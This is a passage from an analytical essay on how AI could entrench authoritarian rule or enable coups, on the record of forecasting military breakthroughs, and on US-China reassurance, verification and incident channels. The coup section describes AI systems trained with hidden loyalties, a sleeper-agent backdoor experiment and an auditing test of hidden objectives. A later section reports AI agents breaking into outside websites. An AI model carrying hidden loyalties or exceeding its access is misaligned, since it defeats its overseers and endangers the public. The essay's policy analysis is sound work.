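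Beraja and colleagues tested whether buying facial-recognition AI reduced unrest by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which neither protesters nor police can control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. They also found that the firms with these contracts innovated more, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than they had before. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and also makes the country more innovative.

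The method is clever, but it counts protests from news reports, and a local government that watches its citizens closely may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The cameras also did not stop crowds in many Chinese cities from protesting against Covid restrictions in November 2022. Police traced some of the protesters afterwards, yet the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

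Most dictators are also in more danger from regime insiders than from protesters, and street cameras help much less against insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while about a fifth fell to popular uprisings or public pressure for democracy.

AI that read every official's messages might also help a ruler guard against generals, but the people who ran it would be a threat too. Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police shot. A ruler could divide the work among rival agencies, as dictators often divide their armed forces, but each agency would see less. AI that needed no human operators would solve this problem only if the ruler could check that nobody had tampered with it, and few rulers could check this without relying on experts.

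Research on other effects of surveillance is less reassuring. Xu Xu, another political scientist, found in 2021 that Chinese counties with an earlier generation of digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. One explanation is that a government able to identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. A later study by the *AI-tocracy* team found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of unrest. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) points out that censorship can hinder research even while surveillance provides data for AI, so tighter control does not always make a country more innovative.

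*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses that AI also makes mass surveillance cheaper and less labour-intensive for democracies. The paper misleadingly describes China's Social Credit System as mass behavioural scoring, when it is largely a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes.

Surprise adds least to this kind of consolidation. Chinese authorities built up their surveillance over many years, partly through public tenders, and foreign governments could watch them do it. Protesters may still be surprised, because they often learn what the cameras can do only when the police arrive. The danger would be more sudden if a government could quickly replace the police with AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that dependence on human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

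### Seizure of power by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same idea to every kind of government. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay or leak, and engineers can resign. If AI could do their jobs, a few people could seize power without them.

South Korea's failed martial law shows how much a leader depends on soldiers' cooperation. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at night and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens blocked their way, and many soldiers avoided using force. Within three hours, 190 legislators had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before morning. The declaration had surprised almost everyone, but the soldiers' hesitation gave the legislators time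 to act. With machines that obeyed only him, Yoon would not have faced this hesitation and could have ignored the vote.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes several ways to seize power. Plotters might subvert the existing armed forces, or a private group might build AI-controlled forces of its own. An elected leader might also use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. This last kind of takeover could be gradual and partly legal, so opponents might see it coming and still disagree about when to resist.

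The simplest way to entrench authoritarian rule would be for a head of government to openly commission AI soldiers and officials that obey him rather than the law, perhaps on the grounds that an emergency requires it. Courts and legislators could object if they learned of the design before the systems were in service.

Hidden loyalties would remove that chance. Someone with enough access during training could make an AI system behave normally until it could help that person take power. If the system helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Armed forces could buy such systems without knowing whom they served.

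Experiments suggest that a crude version is possible. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyal model would have to recognise the right moment for a coup, which is far more complex than responding to a date, so this is only weak evidence that the full version would work. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, three of four teams of auditors discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data. Outside auditors would be in the same position if a company or government refused them that access for fear of theft.

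Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access to the strongest systems. American companies already keep some models in-house for months. If progress were fast enough, a few executives or officials might have AI much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and weapons design, without legislators knowing it existed. Hacking would be particularly useful against automated armed forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a successful cyberattack could disable an enemy's weapons or give the attacker control of them.

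Surprise matters most in a coup, because those who could stop it need time to find out about it and agree on what to do. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days. The employees had great power because the company could not function without them, and they would lose that power if AI did their work. The episode also shows that employees are an unreliable check on a leader, since they used their power to defend Altman from the board that was supposed to supervise him.

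A company would find it much harder to dominate the world economy than to influence one government. Forethought imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought thinks it would more likely double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, which would give its rivals time to catch up and its own government time to intervene.

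Plotters who need weapons face a similar delay, because robots would have to be built before they could replace soldiers. Rival companies and agencies could also use their own AI to look for signs of a plot, and the plotters would have to trust their lives to a system that could take over a country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) points out that predictions of dominance by the first to build superintelligence assume that its operators can control it. If they can't, a coup might leave the AI in charge.

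An AI supplier can also refuse to help, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a government can find another supplier, and a company strong enough to resist an elected government is itself a concentration of power.

### Fear of an authoritarian winner

These dangers give democracies a reason to stay ahead, but trying to stay ahead can make some of the dangers worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became, around 2021 and 2022, a concern about China in particular that then shaped American policy.

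Anthropic argues for an AI lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It says the countries that build the best systems will influence the rules for everyone, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and other surveillance to control ethnic minorities. It also expects that a close race would lead companies and governments to neglect safety. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but that does not make its argument wrong.

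A democratic lead in AI would be most useful against foreign coercion. It would do much less for people inside China, because the government can use AI that is well behind the best to watch and arrest them. Tighter chip controls might limit how much AI the Chinese police can run, but they would not remove the cameras and software already in use. A lead would also do nothing to prevent a coup in the leading country.

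The fear that a breakthrough could entrench authoritarian rule may also be self-fulfilling. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage would endanger the United States. Chinese leaders who heard Americans describe a permanent democratic lead could reasonably conclude that they had to catch up or sabotage the American effort.

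Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race to AGI. He also thinks a very close race would be dangerous. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. Amadori and colleagues quote him as hoping that this would prevent a last-ditch attack. But the offer faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, because China would have to trust a promise from a country it could no longer resist.

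American officials could use fear of China to justify secrecy and emergency powers. A single national AI project might protect American models from theft and stop American companies from racing one another. But it would also give a few officials exclusive access to the strongest systems and a security reason to keep out judges, legislators and outside auditors. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won the AI race would necessarily remain internally stable.

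The Cold War did not bring the dictatorial government that Eisenhower had feared. But in 1956 the FBI began a secret programme to disrupt the American Communist Party, which it later extended to civil rights and anti-war groups. The public learned of the programme only in 1971, when activists stole files from an FBI office and newspapers published them. Congress then investigated and imposed new controls. Congress could still correct the abuse after 15 years, but a group with a fast-growing lead in AI might need far less time to become too powerful to stop.

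## How well technological breakthroughs have been forecast

Warnings of a breakthrough help only if they come in time and are usually right. Forecasters can miss a breakthrough or predict one that never arrives. American intelligence agencies have made both mistakes about hostile states' weapons, and declassified documents show how large the errors were.

### The Soviet bomb

In July 1948 CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman a memorandum on the Soviet atomic programme. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, about ten months before the first date and almost four years before the second.

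Accounts differ on the size of the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but the memorandum they cite does not support that figure. Hillenkoetter understated the error. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that he argued a few weeks after the test that the CIA had not been taken by surprise, since it was wrong by only a "few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date estimated, but the CIA had thought a bomb by then barely possible.

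Hillenkoetter had acknowledged that the CIA could not determine the exact status or schedule of the Soviet atomic project, so its analysts extrapolated from American, British and Canadian experience. They had also heard that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947, which may have encouraged them to expect a late date.

A later estimate, with figures as of July 1, 1949, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, although the evidence was better. Analysts knew of a completed Soviet plant that looked as if it was for extracting plutonium, but they thought they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

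### The missile gap

US intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile program. Their joint 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, states that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in operation in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. A footnote explains that the agencies chose these numbers arbitrarily to illustrate Soviet capacity, not to predict how many missiles the Soviets would have. The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missiles.

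The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only two intercontinental missiles by the end of 1960. American agencies still disagreed widely in mid-1961. A CIA paper from about that time estimated that 50 to 100 missiles were on launchers, and reported that other agencies' estimates had ranged from 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force). In September, the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was probably too high. According to the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the Soviets had deployed their first type of intercontinental missile on only four launchers, not counting any they could have used at the test range.

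| Forecast | Forecast number | Number later found |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, late 1957, for 1960 | 100 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Air Force, late 1957, for 1960 | 500 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960, for the end of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961, for mid-1963 | 75–125 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961, for mid-1963 | 250 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

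The last joint forecast was good because new American satellites had by then photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts had identified launch sites under construction. A site took about two years to build, so they could estimate how many would be ready by 1963. The figure for October 1963 is itself an American estimate, but it rests on much better evidence than the forecasts of the 1950s.

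Forecasting how many missiles the Soviets would deploy was a bigger problem than forecasting when. An internal CIA history (1975) calls the U.S. intelligence agencies' late-1959 forecast of when deployment would begin realistic, and the first Soviet missile went on duty in January 1960. But the agencies had mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and many listeners took this as a forecast of how many they would build. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that it was getting an estimate of probable Soviet numbers for the first time. The Soviets deployed few of their cumbersome first missiles and waited for a better one.

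The Air Force, Democrats running against Eisenhower's record, and Khrushchev also had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet strength. Khrushchev told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

### Iraq

The National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies had "moderate confidence" in the nuclear judgment and thought a weapon unlikely before 2007 to 2009. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

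President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces the error about Iraq's nuclear programme mainly to high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Iraq could have used them in centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Their initial hypothesis that Iraq was hiding weapons was reasonable, but they came to require proof that it was not.

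An earlier mistake had made the agencies more willing to believe in an Iraqi nuclear programme that did not exist. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that its programme was much larger and more advanced than any of them had thought. The commission found that this humbling experience strongly influenced their later assessments.

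### Signals, noise and leaders who do not act

False alarms can also cause misses. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked at RAND, showed this in her 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, whose argument History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises. The United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a potential target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier signs of an attack had not been followed by one, which made the United States less alert. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

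Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that points to what is coming, from noise, the irrelevant or conflicting information around it. Analysts discounted a signal in 1949, the Soviet extraction plant, and later mistook the Iraqi tubes, which were noise, for a signal. Signals and noise are much easier to tell apart afterwards, so histories of surprise tend to make the victims look careless. Collecting more information does not always help, because it also brings in more noise. The satellite photographs of 1961 helped because they showed the launch sites themselves, which left less to interpret.

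In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) puts more of the blame on leaders. Stalin had abundant warning that Germany would attack in 1941, but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might seem provocative. If Betts is right, better intelligence alone would prevent few surprises. His explanation fits the gas attack at Ypres, where commanders did little after a deserter described the cylinders. It fits the Soviet bomb less well, because Truman's advisers gave him the wrong date.

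Betts studied surprise attacks that actually happened. Historians rarely write about leaders who ignored warnings of attacks that never came. Judging whether Stalin was foolish to disregard the warnings he received would also require knowing how often similar warnings had been wrong.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that the distinction between successful and failed warnings can also be too crude. The CIA correctly warned Truman that the Soviet Union would build a nuclear bomb, but got the date wrong. US intelligence agencies were nearly right about when the first Soviet missiles would appear, but badly wrong about how many there would be. Either error harms a government that has to decide whether to build bombers this year.

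### Scoring long-range forecasts

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) tried to measure how often forecasters are right, which famous failures do not show. They collected 81 forecasts of land-warfare technology, nearly all for 2020, from works that five authors had published between 1991 and 2000. The works included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel.

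Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts independently, with at least four judging each one. A forecast earned 1 point if any technologically advanced country had a tested system by 2020, offered one for sale or operated one, even experimentally. It earned 0 if none did, and a fraction if the real technology partly matched the description. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave special consideration to those who knew the field best.

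The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. In an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, Richard Albright found that about 80% of those on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of the rest. He suggested that steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, if AI progress also follows a steady trend.

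The score of 0.76 may overstate the forecasters' skill. Some predictions were easy, such as precision-guided mortar rounds, which Sweden's army already had in the 1990s. Others nearly contradicted each other, so at least one was likely to be right. For example, one author expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected a powerful laser on a combat aircraft.

The scoring rule matters even more for anyone worried about surprise. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were successful. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. Suppose a 1995 forecast predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as fully correct because the weapon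 existed by 2020, but Fye's team would count it as a failure because the weapon appeared before mid-2012.

A government that had planned its defences for 2020 would prefer Fye's rule, which allows a five-year forecast an error of only about 18 months. Read as a forecast that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1953, Hillenkoetter's five-year forecast was correct. It fails Fye's rule because the bomb came much earlier than that.

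*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) also did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of scoring vague statements, and warn that such a miss could lead to a "catastrophic surprise". A forecaster who correctly predicted ten obvious weapons but missed the decisive one would have a perfect score. They nevertheless recommend long-term forecasting to NATO as a guide to managing research. It is better suited to that than to warning, because a research manager can miss some promising ideas without serious harm.

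### Scoring intelligence forecasts

Intelligence forecasts do well on some tests. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Analysts had given a numerical probability for each, which makes it possible to use a standard measure called the Brier score. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

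The Canadian analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was too little confidence, whereas the Iraq estimate was overconfident. But most of their forecasts were about near-term political and military events, which are usually easier to predict than whether a secret weapons programme will succeed.

A good average score can also hide a failure to warn. Suppose that one in 100 feared breakthroughs happens. An analyst who gives each a 1% chance has a Brier score of about 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, but has never alerted anyone. Judging a warning system requires separate figures for the share of real breakthroughs it catches and the share of quiet periods in which it raises a false alarm.

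### Forecasts of AI

People have both overestimated and underestimated AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

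More recent forecasters have often been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on other questions, to predict AI's results on three standard tests by mid-2025. It also asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI did so in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the four outcomes that occurred a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

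The four questions are closely related, so one misjudgement about the pace of AI could explain all the errors. They also concern tests, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AI's military effects. But the experts knew the field and still thought the actual results were unlikely, which is a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones.

Some experts have since become much more alarmed. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. Revising a forecast after underestimating progress is sensible, but the analysts who had underestimated Iraq before 1991 also revised their forecasts, and they overcorrected.

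### Capability tests as warning

Analysts can also forecast AI progress by testing models instead of asking experts. METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt it, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Repeating this for each new model gives a trend that analysts can extrapolate.

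METR's method needs some tasks that are too hard for the model. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take human experts 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. METR attributed the high upper limit to a shortage of long tasks in its collection. Longer tasks are expensive to create because experts have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. The measurements may therefore become unreliable just as models begin to do the long projects, such as independent research, that would most alarm a rival.

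Small changes in a trend can also shift the date given in a warning by years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, models would progress from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about three and a half years. If the doubling time were four months, it would take less than two years. An official who planned for the slower rate could be badly surprised even though no single model had departed far from the trend.

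Tests are most useful when testers get a model before everyone else. AISI's results for Mythos gave banks and governments evidence of the model's hacking ability while Anthropic was still restricting access, so they could start repairing their systems without guessing what a future model might do.

Testers such as METR and AISI cannot warn of a model they do not know about. An intelligence explosion might begin inside a company using an unreleased model for its own research. Governments could require access, but only from companies within their jurisdiction. Chinese laboratories could keep a military model secret from both METR and AISI. Even public work can escape attention, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington.

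Whether a capability will be put to military use is even harder to test. A high score on a hacking test, like the 1958 figure for Soviet missile production, describes what somebody could do. Whether a government will build a weapon around an AI model depends on its plans, its budget and how quickly its armed forces can change. Tests can also underestimate what is possible, because an intelligence agency might combine an ordinary model with secret data and skilled hackers to achieve something that no test of the model alone would predict. Testers also have to think of a use before they can test for it.

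### Why most warnings of a rare breakthrough are false

Even a fairly accurate warning system will raise mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose a government examines 1,000 suspicious foreign projects, ten of which will produce a decisive breakthrough. Its analysts flag 90% of the real breakthroughs and 10% of the other projects.

| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
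| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only nine of the 108 warnings are correct, so a project that sets off a warning has about an 8% chance of producing a breakthrough, even though the analysts judge 90% of all projects correctly. For most of their warnings to be correct, the analysts would have to cut their rate of false alarms from 10% to below 1% without missing more of the real breakthroughs.

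The warning is still informative, because it raises the chance of a breakthrough from 1% to 8%. But leaders who hear that their analysts are 90% accurate may conclude that the breakthrough is 90% likely. In the earlier bargaining example, a declining state did best to attack once it thought its rival's weapon was more than about 30% likely. Leaders who made this mistake would therefore attack, even though the actual chance of 8% is well below that threshold.

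A second, independent warning about the same project would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 8% to 45%, enough to justify an attack in that example. If the second warning merely repeated the first, the chance would stay at 8%. Warnings are often not independent. Nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological-weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission also found that frequent reports in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source.

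The result also depends heavily on how likely a breakthrough was before the warning. If it was 20% instead of 1%, the same warning would raise it to 69%. Two people could therefore receive the same warning, reason correctly and still give a president opposite advice, because one thinks an intelligence explosion is a remote possibility and the other expects one soon. Past cases cannot show whose initial estimate was better, because there has never been an intelligence explosion.

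## What governments can do with early warning

Since most warnings of a rare breakthrough are false, a good response is worth having even if the breakthrough never comes. Installing security updates meets this standard, unlike the invasion of Iraq. Late warning is the most dangerous kind because it leaves time for little except an attack. Responses that take years therefore have to begin before anyone knows which warning will matter.

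### Preparation

The cheapest way for governments to prepare is to talk regularly to the researchers and companies who already know what is coming. Officials in Washington seldom did this before DeepSeek released R1. If Langan Riekhof and Lin are right that unforeseen uses and long-run effects are the greatest risk, officials also need to hear from the people who use a technology.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a more ambitious strategy, which they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however its development unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr suggests building this kind of resilience by dispersing and concealing parts of the AI industry,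 adding spare capacity, and preparing society to keep working when essential systems fail.

Resilience makes both sides less tempted to attack. A rival gains little by striking an industry that would survive, and a government that expects to withstand a new weapon has less reason to destroy it in advance. The Cold War offers some evidence. In 1954 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND showed that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases. The Air Force then planned to keep the bombers in the United States and use the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. This made a Soviet first strike less attractive and required no additional bombs.

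However, protecting an AI industry also protects whatever it is building. If American data centres began moving underground, a rival that relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance would expect to lose that threat, and might act before the move was finished. Hidden data centres would also make it harder for the United States to prove that it was keeping any agreement to limit AI.

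Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer total dominance. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. He accepts that this could change if one clear threshold appeared. His strategy is therefore best suited to the kind of AI progress that is least likely to cause a preventive attack.

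### Reassurance

A state that is pulling ahead can try to convince its rivals that it will not use its lead to destroy them. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he thinks they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what might make such promises believable. It concentrates on a narrow promise by the United States not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made this easy.

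The rival does not have to be certain that the promise will hold. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival is the declining state. War was worth 6 to it, and peace was worth 7 if no new weapon was coming and at most 3.7 if one was. Suppose that the other state, if it kept its promise, would leave today's terms in place after getting the weapon. A declining state that is sure the weapon is coming will keep the peace if it thinks the promise is at least 70% likely to hold. If it thinks the weapon is only 50% likely, a 40% chance that the promise will hold is enough. Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers, and add that a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to last only until then.

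Either kind of state can promise restraint, so a promise has to be backed by an action that would hurt an aggressive state more than a restrained one. Spending money up front does not work, because an aggressive state would willingly spend any amount that a restrained one would. In the same example, the rising state gets 2 if its rival attacks. A restrained state that avoids the attack and keeps to today's split gets 3, so it would spend at most 1 to prevent the war. A state that plans to wait for its weapon and then take all it can gets 6.6, so it would spend up to 4.6.

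A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle. Leaders who make a public commitment may lose support at home or abroad if they break it. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found this risk can make leaders' assurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries could do little to punish a state that had outgrown them.

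They see more promise in escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. In the example, though, the rising state could not offer a big enough deposit, because it gains 4 by breaking its promise once the weapon is ready, while its entire share of the good today is worth 3. A dominant state might also be able to seize the deposit back.

Even a sincere promise may not last, because governments and the people in them change. In November 2026, with two years left in office, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any leader to become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

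The strongest reassurance to other countries would be to make American domination impossible, with AI systems that either lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help no matter who gives the order. As a weaker measure, developers could already write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave, but nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. A model that seems harmless might also help invent a dangerous weapon or design a successor without the same limits. Rules that no later government could remove would themselves be dangerous if they turned out to be bad.

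Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and more feasible if the rival has ordinary doubts about this. Those doubts are greatest well before a breakthrough, so reassurance works best then.

### Verification

A government would not need to trust a rival's promise if it could check that the rival was keeping it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that checking is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart, and when the technology is deeply built into a country's economy and armed forces. Satellites can count missile silos without revealing much else. But a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a chatbot or planning an air campaign, so inspectors would have to go inside and might learn too much. AI presents both difficulties,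 which puts it among the worst candidates for arms control.

Computer chips may offer a way round this, because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and few factories can make them. Some researchers propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a second processor sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules. Two governments could then show each other that these chips had not trained a model above an agreed size, without handing over the model or opening the data centre to inspectors.

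The device would provide no evidence about chips that did not have it, including all those already in use. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Chip guarantees could help with the known systems, but ruling out a secret data centre would mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Proponents of the necessary technology, quoted by Patell and Guest, say it may also take "several years" to develop.

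Partial verification could still be useful. In the earlier game of secret arming, a 40% chance of catching the programme in time was enough to make building unattractive. Electricity use, chip sales and defectors might give a government that good a chance of detecting a huge training run. They would reveal much less about an improvement in algorithms, which a small team could make on computers the government already knew about.

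### Communication between Washington and Beijing

A direct line between governments can stop an accident from looking like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, after Israel mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

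AI creates a new need for this kind of message. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks on their own, had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

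Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. The previous official dialogue on AI had taken place two years earlier, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Economic officials met in New York shortly before the leaders' September summit in Washington. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

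At the September summit the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. Neither passage defines an incident, which could be a stolen model, a cyberattack or a market crash. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that much would depend on what counts as an incident and on who is at each end of the channel.

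The Shenzhen meeting of November 19 produced more statements than rules:

- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear launches. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
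- Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.
- Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

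According to the official texts, the next session of the AI dialogue was due in November. By the end of the month, there was no public report that the dialogue had met separately from the summit.

Even a working hotline is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and act on the results, leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

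The channel is also more useful for explaining accidents than for calming fears of a breakthrough. A government whose AI agent has gone astray wants the other side to know the truth, but it has no such reason to be honest about how close its best laboratory is to AGI.

### Outside scrutiny of AI companies

None of these measures would stop a small group from using a sudden lead to seize power in its own country. Such a plot depends on secrecy, and outsiders working inside AI companies might discover it. They could test the strongest models before release, look for hidden loyalties, and check who was using them and for what. Anthropic's 2025 experiment with teams of auditors offers some evidence that inside access helps.

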